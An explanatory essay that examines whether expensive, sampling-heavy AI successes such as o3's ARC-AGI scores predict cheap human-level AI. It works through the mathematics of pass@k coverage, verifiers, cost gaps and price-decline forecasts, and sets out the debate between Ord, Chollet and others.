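# Does capability bought with massive sampling and search predict efficient human-level AI?

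## The question and the terms it depends on

In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's language model o3 scored about as well as people on a set of simple visual puzzles, but cost thousands of dollars a puzzle. ARC Prize, which runs the test, had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle. It told readers in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) to expect such abilities to compete with human work "within a fairly short timeline". The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), estimated that this would take about five years and thought the result was only weak evidence about the pace of progress.

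Whenever an AI system reaches a human score by spending heavily on computation for each question, people disagree about what the score means. It may be an early sign of an ability that will soon be cheap. Or almost any model might find the right answer given enough attempts, in which case the score reflects the amount spent more than the quality of the model. Deciding between these readings requires some knowledge of what the extra computation does.

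### How a model spends computation on an answer

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model uses the question and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. Each token requires one pass through the network, according to the lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, so a longer answer takes more computation.

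Because the draw is random, the same question can get a different answer each time. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. High values spread the choice over many tokens, and at zero the software always takes the most probable one. In practice, even zero does not guarantee identical answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which one model was asked 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. It produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The differences came from rounding. A server handles requests in batches whose size varies with demand, and the batch size changes the order in which the chips add numbers, which changes the last digits of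 the results. Someone who wants many attempts at a problem normally adds to this variation by setting the temperature above zero. One different token early in a solution can lead to a different method, so a second attempt may succeed where the first failed.

Test-time compute, or inference compute, is the computation a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) describes adding more of it as a way to improve a model's outputs without changing its weights, the numbers set by training. Because its weights don't change, a model that finds an answer on its thousandth attempt has learned nothing from the other 999, and it will start from the same place if asked the same question again.

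There are three main ways to use more computation on a problem. The model can reason for longer, writing out intermediate steps, checks and corrections before answering. It can produce more samples, which are complete, independent attempts at the problem. Or a program can guide the model through a tree of partial solutions. The model proposes several next steps, a scoring function rates them, and the program extends the promising ones and drops the rest. Xia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning*, add another method, in which the model revises a finished answer in response to feedback, and they note that developers often combine the methods. "Search" means any procedure that generates and compares many candidate answers or steps before settling on one, so picking the best of a thousand samples is a crude form of search.

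The methods differ in how long they take as well as in how much computation they use. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) distinguishes the total number of tokens, which measures the computation used, from the number that the model must produce one after another, which sets the shortest possible wait. A hundred samples of 10,000 tokens each total a million tokens, but a data centre can run them side by side in the time of one. A single million-token chain of reasoning uses as many tokens but takes a hundred times as long. The benefit of extra computation also depends on the method. Across eight open models, Agarwal and colleagues found that no method was always best. One form of guided search, which carries forward several of the most probable partial answers, gave flat or falling accuracy as they widened it.

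### Coverage, single attempts and the verifier

When a model makes many attempts, its "score" could mean at least three things. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at each of ten problems. All 100 are right on each of three problems, 60 are right on each of two, only one is right on each of four, and none are right on the last.

The single-attempt score (pass@1) is the share of problems that the model solves with one sample. Here 424 of the 1,000 attempts are right, so the score is about 42%. Coverage (pass@k) is the share of problems that at least one of k samples solves. With 100 samples per problem, the same model solves nine of the ten problems, so its coverage is 90%.

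Coverage at smaller values of k falls in between, and researchers can estimate it from the same batch of attempts. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use a standard formula: if c of N samples are right, the chance that a random k of them include at least one right answer is

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For a problem with one right answer in 100 samples, ten random samples include it 10% of the time. Averaged over the ten problems, coverage at ten samples is about 54%.

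To turn coverage into a usable result, a verifier has to pick out the right answer. The verifier can be a set of unit tests for a computer program, a proof checker for a formal proof, a vote among the samples, or another model that grades them. With a perfect proof checker, the imaginary model delivers all nine of its solutions. With a majority vote, the same model delivers only five, because on the four hardest problems some wrong answer will almost certainly turn up more often than the single right one. Xia and colleagues point out that most tasks have no perfect verifier and that imperfect ones make mistakes, such as accepting a program that passes its tests but fails further ones, or a mathematical solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning.

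Brown and colleagues note that any model that gives every possible text a nonzero probability will reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples. By that standard, a program that types at random can prove any theorem whose proof is short enough to write down. So a coverage figure means little without the number of samples behind it, and the interesting cases are those where that number is large but practical.

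### Costs paid once and costs paid every time

A developer trains a model once and then runs it for as long as people want to use it, so the training cost per answer falls with use. If training costs $100 million, it adds ten cents to the cost of each answer when the model answers a billion questions, and one cent when it answers ten billion. Test-time compute has to be paid for with every answer, so a method that needs $1,000 of computation for one answer needs another $1,000 for the next.

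Training a model takes far more computation than running it once. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the number of operations in a single inference is usually close to the square root of the number used in training, so a model trained with 10^24 operations uses about 10^12 per inference. Yet popular models run so often that all their inferences together can take much more computation than training did. Developers can also trade one for the other, for example by training a model for longer so that it needs less computation in use. In another analysis, Epoch AI estimates that in many cases this trade works over a range of a few factors of ten at most.

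The cost per answer matters far more for wide use than for a single demonstration. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers a new model that needs 100 times more test-time compute. The same stock of chips could then handle only 1% as many tasks as it could with an equally able model that did not need the extra compute. Ord concludes that there may be a period in which human-level AI exists but costs more than the human labour it could replace. A reply from Epoch AI accepts that nobody can spread inference costs over later uses, but argues that the high costs may not last, because the price of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly. Both could be true, in which case the question is how long human-level AI would remain more expensive than human labour.

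### What "human-level" and "efficient" mean

People were confusing two meanings of "human-level AI" well before o3. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, distinguished a machine that can do what a human does at any cost from one that can do it at human cost. The first meaning matters for how people will react to such a machine and whether it could do serious damage, while the second matters for wages, economic growth and the use of AI to speed up AI research. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, thought the any-cost version "could plausibly be built years before" the human-cost one, and complained that people tend to imagine the two arriving together.

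Some definitions of human-level AI include price. In the 2016 and 2022 surveys that AI Impacts cites, AI researchers estimated when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A test score doesn't account for price, and it covers only one kind of task. "Human-level" on a test therefore means only that a system matches the score of people who took it. "Efficient" means that the system does so for no more than a person would charge for the same work.

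The cost gap is the price of completing a task with an AI system divided by the price that would count as efficient. If a system costs $500 to do a job that a person does for $5, the cost gap is 100. When AI Impacts wrote its original page, it knew of few computer applications that cost more than ten times as much as a human doing the same work. That suggested a short delay between the two kinds of human-level AI, though AI Impacts thought its length was hard to infer. Ord put the gap for o3 at about 1,000.

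### From an expensive success to a forecast

The hopeful reading of an expensive success packs several claims into one. Laid out separately, they are:

1. The success shows real ability, and is more than the product of many guesses and a good verifier.
2. The price of that ability will fall.
3. It will fall fast enough to matter for the forecast in question.
4. Success on the test stands for human-level ability in general.

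Observers who seem to disagree about this question are often addressing different parts of it. ARC Prize held that o3's scores did not come from brute force alone and that costs would drop dramatically over months and years, but it denied that the model had general human-level intelligence because it still failed some very easy puzzles. Ord did not dispute that prices fall. In the Forethought essay, he questioned how fast they fall and how much of the improvement came from a better model rather than a bigger budget.

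The claims can also fail separately. A model might have a real ability that stays expensive because each use requires a long search. The cost of reaching a given score might fall sharply because developers trained their models on similar questions, with little improvement at other tasks. And a cheap, solid ability to solve visual puzzles might not help us predict whether a model could run a laboratory or a law firm.

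For that reason, no single kind of evidence can settle the question. The mathematics of repeated attempts, and experiments that give an unchanged model more attempts, mostly help show whether the ability is real. Whether its price can fall by more than chip prices do depends partly on whether developers can train a new model on the results of an expensive search so that it succeeds in fewer attempts. Price records and the later history of tests that AI systems first passed at great cost help show how quickly the price falls. Inferring general human-level ability from a test result requires evidence from new tests and from paid work, and a falling price supports this inference least.

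### The waiting time

The claim about speed is the easiest to put into numbers. The fixed-score price is the lowest price at which any model reaches a given score on a given test. Suppose that it starts at G times the efficient price and that each year divides it by r. After t years the remaining gap is G / r^t, and it closes when r^t equals G. The waiting time in years is therefore

T = ln(G) / ln(r).

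A gap of 100 times closes in two years with a tenfold yearly fall. Ord's estimate for o3 uses the same calculation with a gap of 1,000 times and a fourfold yearly fall, which gives just under five years.

The wait depends much less on G than on r. If the gap were 2,000 rather than Ord's estimate of 1,000, the wait at a fourfold yearly fall in price would grow by only six months. But with the gap at 1,000, a tenfold yearly fall shortens the wait to three years and a twofold fall stretches it to ten. The exact cost of a famous result therefore usually matters little to a forecast, while a modest disagreement about the rate of price decline can shift it by years.

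r is also the harder number to know in advance. Using the formula means assuming that r is constant and that a rate measured on some tasks will hold for others. Ord's fourfold figure combined cheaper hardware with past gains in training efficiency, and according to the Forethought essay, gains at test time could be faster or slower than that. A more basic limit is that the formula needs a first success to start from. If no model can yet complete a task at any price, G is undefined and the formula gives no date.

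## Why many attempts bring slow, steady gains: the mathematics

Each time researchers give a language model ten times as many attempts at every problem, its coverage tends to rise by about the same number of percentage points. This pattern is called log-linear returns because coverage forms a roughly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts. Brown and colleagues saw coverage keep rising this way as the number of attempts grew 10,000-fold.

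Both sides of the dispute can cite such a curve. It looks like brute force because each equal gain takes ten times as many attempts as the one before, but the continued gains also look like ability. The curve's shape doesn't show which side is right, because it mostly reflects how much the problems on a test differ in difficulty.

### One problem at a time

Suppose that a model solves a certain problem with probability p on each attempt. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

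1 − (1 − p)^k.

The chance that all k attempts fail falls exponentially, since each further attempt multiplies it by the same factor. With p at 5%, it halves about every 14 attempts and drops to 1% after 90. A single problem therefore usually stays unsolved until k gets near 1/p and is almost certainly solved soon afterwards, rather than showing slow, steady gains. For small p, raising the chance of a success from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times as many attempts, or 1.3 orders of magnitude.

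Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) asked in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* why the average over a test improves so slowly if the failure rate on every problem falls exponentially with more attempts. They checked both patterns on data from Brown and colleagues, who had drawn 10,000 attempts at each of 128 problems from MATH, a set of mathematics questions. The models were from Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, as the formula predicts, but the average across the 128 problems fell far more slowly.

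### Many problems of different difficulty

A four-problem test shows how this happens. If the model's success rates on the problems are 0.5, 0.05, 0.005 and 0.0005, its single-attempt score is their average, about 14%. Applying the formula to each problem and averaging gives coverage of about 36% at ten attempts, 61% at 100 and 85% at 1,000.

Each tenfold increase in attempts adds between 22 and 25 points because it lets the model solve roughly one more problem. The first problem takes a few attempts, the second tens, the third hundreds and the fourth thousands. The extra attempts add nothing on problems the model has already solved, and little on those that are still too hard.

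The slow gains disappear without the spread in difficulty. If all four problems had the same 14% success rate, the single-attempt score would not change, but coverage would reach 78% at ten attempts and more than 99.9% at 100.

In general, coverage at k attempts is roughly the share of problems whose success rate per attempt is above 1/k. The match is only approximate because the chance of solving a problem rises gradually with more attempts. A log-linear curve therefore means that the test has about the same number of problems in each tenfold range of difficulty. For instance, about as many problems take the model 10 to 100 attempts as take it 100 to 1,000. Each further gain of similar size takes ten times as many extra attempts as the last. In the example, the first 22 points of improvement take nine extra attempts per problem, the next 25 take 90 more, and the next 24 take 900 more.

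### The theorem

The curve that Brown and colleagues fitted to their results is an exponentiated power law:

c ≈ exp(−a k^(−b)).

Here c is coverage, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are positive numbers that differ by model and test. Taking logarithms gives −log(c) ≈ a k^(−b). The single-attempt score is e^(−a), and b determines how quickly further attempts raise coverage. The formula fits most tests and models well, though Brown and colleagues found some curves it fit poorly, especially on formal proofs.

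Schaeffer and colleagues worked out which spread of difficulty produces this law. Let f(p) be the density of success rates across the test, so that f(p) dp is the share of problems with rates in a small interval dp around p. The share that remains unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k:

1 − c = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp.

For large k, (1 − p)^k is almost equal to e^(−kp), which is negligible unless p is of the order of 1/k or smaller. Only the shape of f close to zero matters, then. Suppose that f(p) is close to C p^(b−1) there, for some constants C and b above zero. Substituting u = kp gives

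1 − c ≈ C k^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C Γ(b) k^(−b),

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a number that depends only on b. When coverage is close to 100%, −log(c) and 1 − c are nearly the same, so the negative log of coverage also falls as k^(−b). *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) uses the same substitution to get the same result for any set of success rates that follows a power law near zero.

Conversely, if the negative log of coverage falls as k^(−b) for large k, then f(p) must behave like p^(b−1) near zero. The proof of this converse assumes that f is reasonably smooth near zero and that no problems have a success rate of exactly zero. Any such problems would keep coverage below 100%, however many attempts were made.

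The exponent b is thus smaller when more problems have success rates close to zero. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1 and coverage after k attempts is exactly 1 − 1/(k + 1), so ten times the attempts leave about a tenth of the failures. Schaeffer and colleagues found a b of 0.370 for the largest Pythia model on MATH. With that exponent, once coverage is high, halving the remaining failures takes about 6.5 times as many attempts. For the smallest model, b was 0.194, and halving them takes about 36 times as many.

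The theorem covers only the end of the curve, where the model has solved nearly everything, and published curves often stop well before that. Lower down, the exponentiated power law fits well, but without a proof. With attempts on a logarithmic axis, it is an S-shape with a long, almost straight middle. It is steepest at a coverage of about 37%, where another tenfold increase in attempts adds about 85 × b percentage points, or 31 points for the largest Pythia model. Between 15% and 65% coverage, the slope stays at least about three-quarters of that maximum, so returns measured only in this range will look log-linear.

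An exactly straight line needs a slightly different spread, with equal shares of problems in every tenfold band between a lowest and a highest success rate. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that this spread does not produce a power law at large k. Once k is well past the point where even the hardest problem is likely to be solved, the expected share of unsolved problems shrinks exponentially. The four-problem example follows this pattern, with an expected 99.8% solved at 10,000 attempts.

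Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures about why tests have the spread of difficulty that produces a steady slope. People who design tests may deliberately include problems from easy to hard, and researchers may pay more attention to results that form a neat pattern. If so, the slope partly reflects how people build and choose tests, and it would be a mistake to read it as a law about how models think.

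The tail of hard problems also makes a single-attempt score a poor guide to results with many attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that with many attempts it hardly matters whether a problem has a success rate of 0.25 or 0.75, and proposes spending most of a sampling budget on the hardest problems. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the success rates, then calculate the coverage curve from it. On artificial data with a known exponent, this took 100 to 10,000 times less sampling than fitting a line to the coverage curve. So a developer can often forecast what a very large number of attempts would achieve without running them, but forecasting what the next model will achieve is a separate problem.

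### From many attempts now to one attempt later

If a developer trains a new model whose success rate on each of the four problems is ten times as high, capped at 1, the rates become 1, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005. The new model's single-attempt score is about 39%, close to the old model's 36% coverage at ten attempts. The new model's coverage is 61% at ten attempts and 85% at 100, which matches the old model's coverage at 100 and 1,000 attempts.

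*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) shows that the chance of at least one success in k attempts is at most kp and at least 1 − e^(−kp), where p is the success rate of a single attempt. So if every problem's success rate rises k-fold, with a cap at 1, the new single-attempt score is between 1 and 1.58 times the old coverage at k attempts, whatever the mix of difficulties. Most of the excess comes from problems whose old success rate was near 1/k, which the old model solved about 63% of the time in k attempts and the new one always solves in one.

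The cap is artificial, since training seldom makes a model perfect on a problem it used to solve half the time. If we instead assume that training multiplies the odds of success by ten, a success rate of 0.5 rises to 0.91 and small rates grow almost tenfold. The new score is then 33%, a little below the old coverage of 36%.

Coverage today therefore predicts a later single-attempt score only if training raises the rare success rates roughly in proportion, and coverage at k attempts predicts the score after a rise of about k-fold. The rise in rare rates matters because training can also produce the same score by improving only the easier problems. If it lifts the success rates on the two easiest problems to 1 and 0.55 and does nothing for the other two, the single-attempt score is again 39%.

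| Attempts per problem | Old model | All rates up tenfold | Only the two easiest improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 39% | 39% |
| 10 | 36% | 61% | 51% |
| 100 | 61% | 85% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 99.8% | 85% |

The two new models score the same on a single attempt, and both seem to confirm a forecast based on the old model's coverage at ten attempts. But with 100 or 1,000 attempts, the model in the last column solves no more problems than the old one did. If its developer keeps improving it in the same way, its single-attempt score will stall at 50%, and the old model's 85% coverage at 1,000 attempts will have been a wrong forecast of that score.

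Even when the condition holds, the curve doesn't show when models will improve. It shows how much higher success rates would raise a test score. In this example, a tenfold rise in success rates adds about 25 points. Whether that rise takes six months or six years depends on developers' training methods, and can't be determined from a graph of one model's attempts.

### The sideways shift

Multiplying every small success rate by the same factor shifts the whole coverage curve left on a logarithmic axis without changing its shape. Brown and colleagues found something close to this among models of different sizes in the Llama, Gemma and Pythia families. When they shifted the curves in each family sideways so that all of them passed through the same starting point, the curves nearly overlapped. Raising coverage from one given level to another therefore took roughly the same multiple of attempts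 for every model in a family.

That is encouraging for the hopeful reading, since it suggests that bigger models raise rare success rates along with common ones. But the overlap is only approximate. In the exponentiated power law, a pure sideways shift changes a and leaves b alone. The fits by Schaeffer and colleagues for Pythia on MATH show b rising with every step in size:

| Pythia model (parameters) | a | b |
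|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 8.026 | 0.194 |
| 160 million | 6.591 | 0.280 |
| 410 million | 5.524 | 0.286 |
| 1 billion | 5.452 | 0.315 |
| 2.8 billion | 4.104 | 0.336 |
| 6.9 billion | 4.255 | 0.348 |
| 12 billion | 4.113 | 0.370 |

On these fitted curves, the smallest model needs about 31 attempts to match one attempt by the largest. If the difference were a pure shift, it would need 310 to match ten, but it needs about 2,500. These figures are uncertain because the fits are rough at the low end. For the 160-million-parameter model, the curve gives a single-attempt score of 0.14%, but Brown and colleagues measured 0.27%. Still, the larger models clearly gained most on the hardest problems, so a small model's coverage would have understated the progress to come.

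A model that needs fewer attempts can still use more computation. The largest Pythia model has about 170 times as many parameters as the smallest, and each token takes very roughly 170 times as much computation. Running the small model 31 times matches the score the large model gets in one attempt, and takes less computation. The large model needs less computation only at higher levels of coverage. Training reduces the computation needed per success only if success rates rise faster than the computation per attempt.

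Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, separate the two ways in which training can change a coverage curve. They follow each problem's log-odds of success, log(p / (1 − p)), which for small p is almost the same as log(p), and describe a period of training by

log-odds after = Λ + ν × log-odds before,

plus some noise, because individual problems gain more or less than the average. The number Λ is a shift that all problems share. It multiplies small success rates by e^Λ, which has the same effect as multiplying the number of attempts by e^Λ. The number ν stretches or squeezes the differences between problems, and changes the exponent from b to roughly b / ν. When ν is 1, the curve keeps its slope and old coverage is a good forecast. When ν is above 1, easy problems gain more than hard ones and the curve flattens, so the forecast is too optimistic. When ν is below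 1, hard problems gain more and the forecast is too cautious.

Theory alone does not show which of these outcomes is more likely. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) analyses a linear model trained on fixed features, in which some questions have inherently noisier answers than others. More training data at first makes the coverage curve steeper, until its slope reaches a limit set by the noisiest questions. After that, extra data lowers the failure rate by the same factor at any large number of attempts, which amounts to a sideways shift. This system is much simpler than a language model writing out a proof. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards its successful attempts, can instead flatten the curve. Decugis and colleagues found that one standard version did so on software problems, with b falling from 0.39 to 0.34, while versions that gave more weight to hard problems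 roughly preserved the slope.

### Where the forecast breaks down

More attempts don't help when the success rate is zero. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, none of the Pythia models solved anything in 10,000 attempts per problem. Their success rates may not be exactly zero, since a rate of up to about 3 in 10,000 is still plausible after 10,000 failures on one problem. But a rate too small to observe is no more useful than zero for forecasting or for training, because there are no successes to learn from. *DecompRL* (Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues, 2026) argues that repeated sampling and reinforcement learning both fail in this situation.

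Their own remedy shows that a success rate also depends on the method of search. They train a model to split a program into functions, write several versions of each and test the combinations. Suppose that a program needs six functions and that the model gets each one right a tenth of the time. A complete program written in one go then works one time in a million. If the model instead writes eight versions of each function, which takes as much code as eight complete programs, the chance that it has at least one correct version of all six is about 3.4%. Finding a working combination may require up to 262,144 tests, which is practical only if each test takes little compute. The plan that divides up the work must also be sound. Under those conditions, a better search may solve a problem that looks hopeless under independent attempts.

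Lucky guesses cause the opposite problem, because they produce a success rate above zero that means little. If the answers on a test are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a program that picks one at random has a 63% chance of hitting the right one in 1,000 attempts. To do much better, training has to replace the guessing with a method of solution, and the guesser's coverage is no evidence of whether that will happen. Pure guessing at one fixed rate would be easy to spot, since coverage would jump at around 1,000 attempts instead of climbing steadily. But real tests mix answers that are easy to guess with answers that are hard to guess, and a model can often narrow the range to a few plausible values, so guessing can also produce a gradual climb. Lucky guesses are much less of a risk for computer programs and formal proofs, which are too long to produce by chance. They also seem to have been rare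 on at least one set of school mathematics questions, where Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct final answers and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them.

The formula for k attempts also assumes that they are independent. Separate samples from an unchanged model, given the same prompt, meet this assumption. If the model makes the same mistake in 95% of its samples, its success rate is at most 5%, and the formula already accounts for that. Attempts are no longer independent when they share something, such as a plan or the first half of a solution. Suppose a model picks a workable plan one time in ten, and each attempt under a workable plan succeeds half the time. A fresh attempt then succeeds 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one of 100 fresh attempts succeeds is 99.4%. If all 100 follow one plan, the chance is about 10%, and more attempts under that plan will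 not raise it. Errors can also share a cause across problems. If twenty hard problems all depend on one technique that the model hardly ever uses, training may improve results on all twenty or on none, and the smooth curve does not show how much the gains depend on that technique.

The last requirement is a verifier, because a majority vote tends to miss rare right answers. Brown and colleagues found that performance with majority voting and scoring models levelled off at around 100 samples, while coverage kept rising.

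*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) models an imperfect verifier that scores right and wrong answers from two different distributions and selects the top-scoring answer. A simpler version, in which the verifier accepts every answer that reaches a pass mark, shows why its errors do the most harm when right answers are rare. If the verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, 99% of accepted answers are right for a problem with a success rate of 0.5, but fewer than 5% are right at a success rate of 0.0005. Drawing more samples does not improve that share.

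The lack of a verifier at the time of use is less of a problem for forecasting, though. Researchers who have the answer key can still measure coverage, and a later model that gets the answer right in one attempt doesn't need anyone to choose among its samples. It matters more whether the developer had a reliable check during training, because reinforcement learning needs one to determine which attempts to reward.

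### Why the curve alone cannot decide

A log-linear curve doesn't show whether any of these conditions holds. It depends only on the model's present success rates, and very different causes can produce the same rate. For example, a model might solve each of two problems about once in 2,000 attempts. On the first, it picks at random among 2,000 plausible answers. The second takes eleven steps, and the model gets each step right half the time, for an overall success rate of 1 in 2,048. The two problems have almost the same effect on a coverage curve.

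Suppose training improves the model's reasoning so that it gets each step right 80% of the time. Its success rate on the eleven-step problem rises to 8.6%, about 176 times what it was, but its success rate on the other problem may not change at all. On a whole test of multi-step problems, the curve would get steeper as well as shift sideways, as it did with the larger Pythia models, because longer solutions gain more from better steps. A test full of guessable answers could start from an identical curve and gain very little. Telling the two tests apart requires reading the successful attempts, or training the model and measuring its success rates on the hard problems again.

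## Brute force or real ability: the arguments

When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published a chart of accuracy against test-time compute. The points lay on a nearly straight line, but the compute axis was logarithmic and had no numbers. People drew different conclusions from this chart and the o3 results that followed in December. Some suspected brute force, some saw a new ability, and others thought that using a lot of compute gave an early look at what ordinary models would soon do with much less.

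### The signature of brute force

In the Forethought essay, Toby Ord argued for suspicion because an exponential increase in costs is "the characteristic signature of brute force". Costs often rise that way, Ord wrote, when someone tries the most basic approach over and over. Ord compared o1's chart with the repeated-sampling curves from Brown and colleagues, which are also close to straight between about 20% and 80%. Because the shapes were similar and o1's chart had an unlabelled axis, readers could not tell from it whether o1 did any better than plain resampling.

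Ord did not conclude that o1 was brute force, because refined methods can have exponential costs too. He guessed that o1 did better than brute force, since otherwise it would not have taken so long to develop. The o3 results left the same doubt. All the published scores were at budgets well above o1's, so outsiders could not compare the two models at the same budget. OpenAI had also trained o3 on some of the public puzzles.

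The signature is weaker evidence than it sounds, for two reasons. First, "exponential" in computer science usually describes how the compute needed grows with the size of a problem. Ord's curves show how it grows with the percentage of a test solved, which depends heavily on the test's mix of easy and hard problems. Second, by the same argument, GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3 would count as brute force, because returns to training are poor too, as Ord points out in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). In OpenAI's early data, halving a model's prediction error took about a million times as much compute, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much as the model before.

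Another version of the charge relies on the design of the puzzles instead of the curve. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Pfister and Jud (2025) argue in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* that this format suits "massive trialling". The rules combine a small stock of operations, such as mirroring or recolouring, and a solver can check any candidate rule against the examples before submitting an answer. Few problems outside mathematics and programming let a solver try wrong answers without consequences; pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine, for example, spoils the drink.

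They are right about the puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) had already acknowledged that brute force with no AI at all could solve at least half of them. Their account of what o3 did is less certain because it relies on an outsider's speculative description of how o3 works. But the coffee machine example is still a good reason not to assume that a high score on these puzzles will carry over to other work.

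### Chollet's reading: a new ability

The speculative description came from François Chollet, who created the puzzles and wrote ARC Prize's report on o3. Chollet thought o3 could do something earlier models could not: "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results."

GPT-3 scored 0% on the puzzles, GPT-4 close to 0% and GPT-4o 5%, so four years of larger models and more data had barely raised scores. Chollet explains this by comparing a language model to a store of small programs absorbed from human writing. For a familiar task, the model only has to retrieve one of them and run it in response to a prompt. A new task requires combining several into a program it has never seen. According to Chollet, o3 does this by searching through possible chains of reasoning, presumably with a second model to rate them, and the chain it selects is the new program. He saw a weakness in this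 method, because a computer can run a Python program and check the output, but only another model can judge a chain of reasoning in English, and it may judge badly on unfamiliar tasks.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *OpenAI's o3* (Interconnects, 2024) that o3 did not use a separate search program. ARC Prize had reported that o3 used 5.7 billion tokens on 100 puzzles with 1,024 samples each, or about 55,000 tokens per sample. One model can write that much in a single pass, so Lambert inferred that o3 answered each puzzle 1,024 times and submitted the most common answer. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, gave a similar account in a post quoted in *o3 oh my* (2024), saying that o1 was "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning and that o3 took that training further.

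If Lambert is right, Chollet was wrong about the mechanism but could still be right about GPT-4. The model would try approaches and backtrack within each chain of reasoning, as it learned to do in training. This would reduce the computation needed, because learned behavior improves every sample, including the first, whereas an external search has to be run in full each time.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell took a middle position. Mitchell first called the o3 result brute force, then wrote in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024) that "heuristic search" was a better term, because a trained model generates each chain of reasoning intelligently. Mitchell still doubted that o3 had grasped the concepts in the puzzles, and wanted to see it tested on variations. An earlier AI system that played the video game Breakout very well did dramatically worse when researchers moved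 the paddle up by a few pixels.

### The preview view

Replying to readers of *Teaching AI to reason* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Benjamin Todd (2025) wrote that extra test-time compute mainly serves to "pull forward" more advanced capabilities by one or two years. In the post's hypothetical example, a model in 2028 can answer some question for $1, and a user in 2026 might get the same answer by paying $100,000 for an earlier model to think 100,000 times as long. Few people would pay that, but it could be well worth the price for an important scientific question.

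Noam Brown of OpenAI makes a similar claim in *RL for LLMs* (2026), lecture slides for a Stanford course. He suggests that capabilities that cost $1 million today might cost $100 next year, and that society can use the time in between to prepare. He adds that safety evaluations typically spend less than $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million.

Both examples assume very fast price falls. Todd's requires prices to fall about 316-fold a year for two years, and Brown's requires a 10,000-fold fall in one year. A footnote in Todd's post says inference costs fall three- to tenfold a year. At those rates, a 100,000-fold gap takes between five and ten and a half years to close, and one or two years is enough to close only a three- to 100-fold gap. The price of a particular result can fall faster if a new model can directly solve a problem that the old one needed search to solve. But then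 the forecast depends on such a model arriving, and the expensive result doesn't show when it will.

The $100,000 also might not buy the answer. Todd relies on an estimate that thinking 100,000 times as long is worth a 1,000-fold increase in training compute. But Epoch AI has estimated that in many cases this kind of trade works over a few factors of ten at most.

One reader asked Todd how the preview view fits with Chollet's claim of a new ability, if extra thinking only brings forward what larger models would do anyway. Todd replied that reinforcement learning, which is part of training, gives a model abilities it can't get from predicting internet text, while longer thinking brings results forward. If so, both views could be true of o3.

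### Costs that cannot be shared

A common objection to the preview view is that nobody will scale test-time compute very far, because developers cannot spread its cost over later uses as they can with the cost of training. Ord writes in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) that such costs "can't be made up in volume".

This limits how early a preview can come. If nobody will pay more than 1,000 times the efficient price, then even the most advanced result anyone buys will become efficient once prices fall 1,000-fold. By the earlier formula, that takes about five years if prices fall fourfold a year, or three years if they fall tenfold.

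The objection has less force when an answer has to be found only once. A mathematical proof or a new drug can justify a huge search because everyone can use the result. Answers found this way can also improve the next model. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a comment quoted by Willison (2025), argued that much of the point of a model like o1 is to produce training data. When the model happens to reach a right answer, the developer can cut out the dead ends and train a successor on the clean version. The computation used in the search is then spread across all the successor's uses, as long as the successor learns from the data.

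### Does an older model get there with the same budget?

One way to test Chollet's claim about GPT-4 is to give an older model as much compute as the new one. Ryan Greenblatt had tried something close to this six months before o3. ARC Prize found that GPT-4o solved 9% of the public evaluation puzzles when asked directly for the answers. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), Greenblatt describes reaching 50% on a sample of those puzzles by having the model write about 8,000 Python programs per puzzle. About 5,000 were first attempts, and about 3,000 were attempts to repair the 12 most promising ones. He ran the programs on the example grids and selected three answers to submit by a vote among the programs that got every example right.

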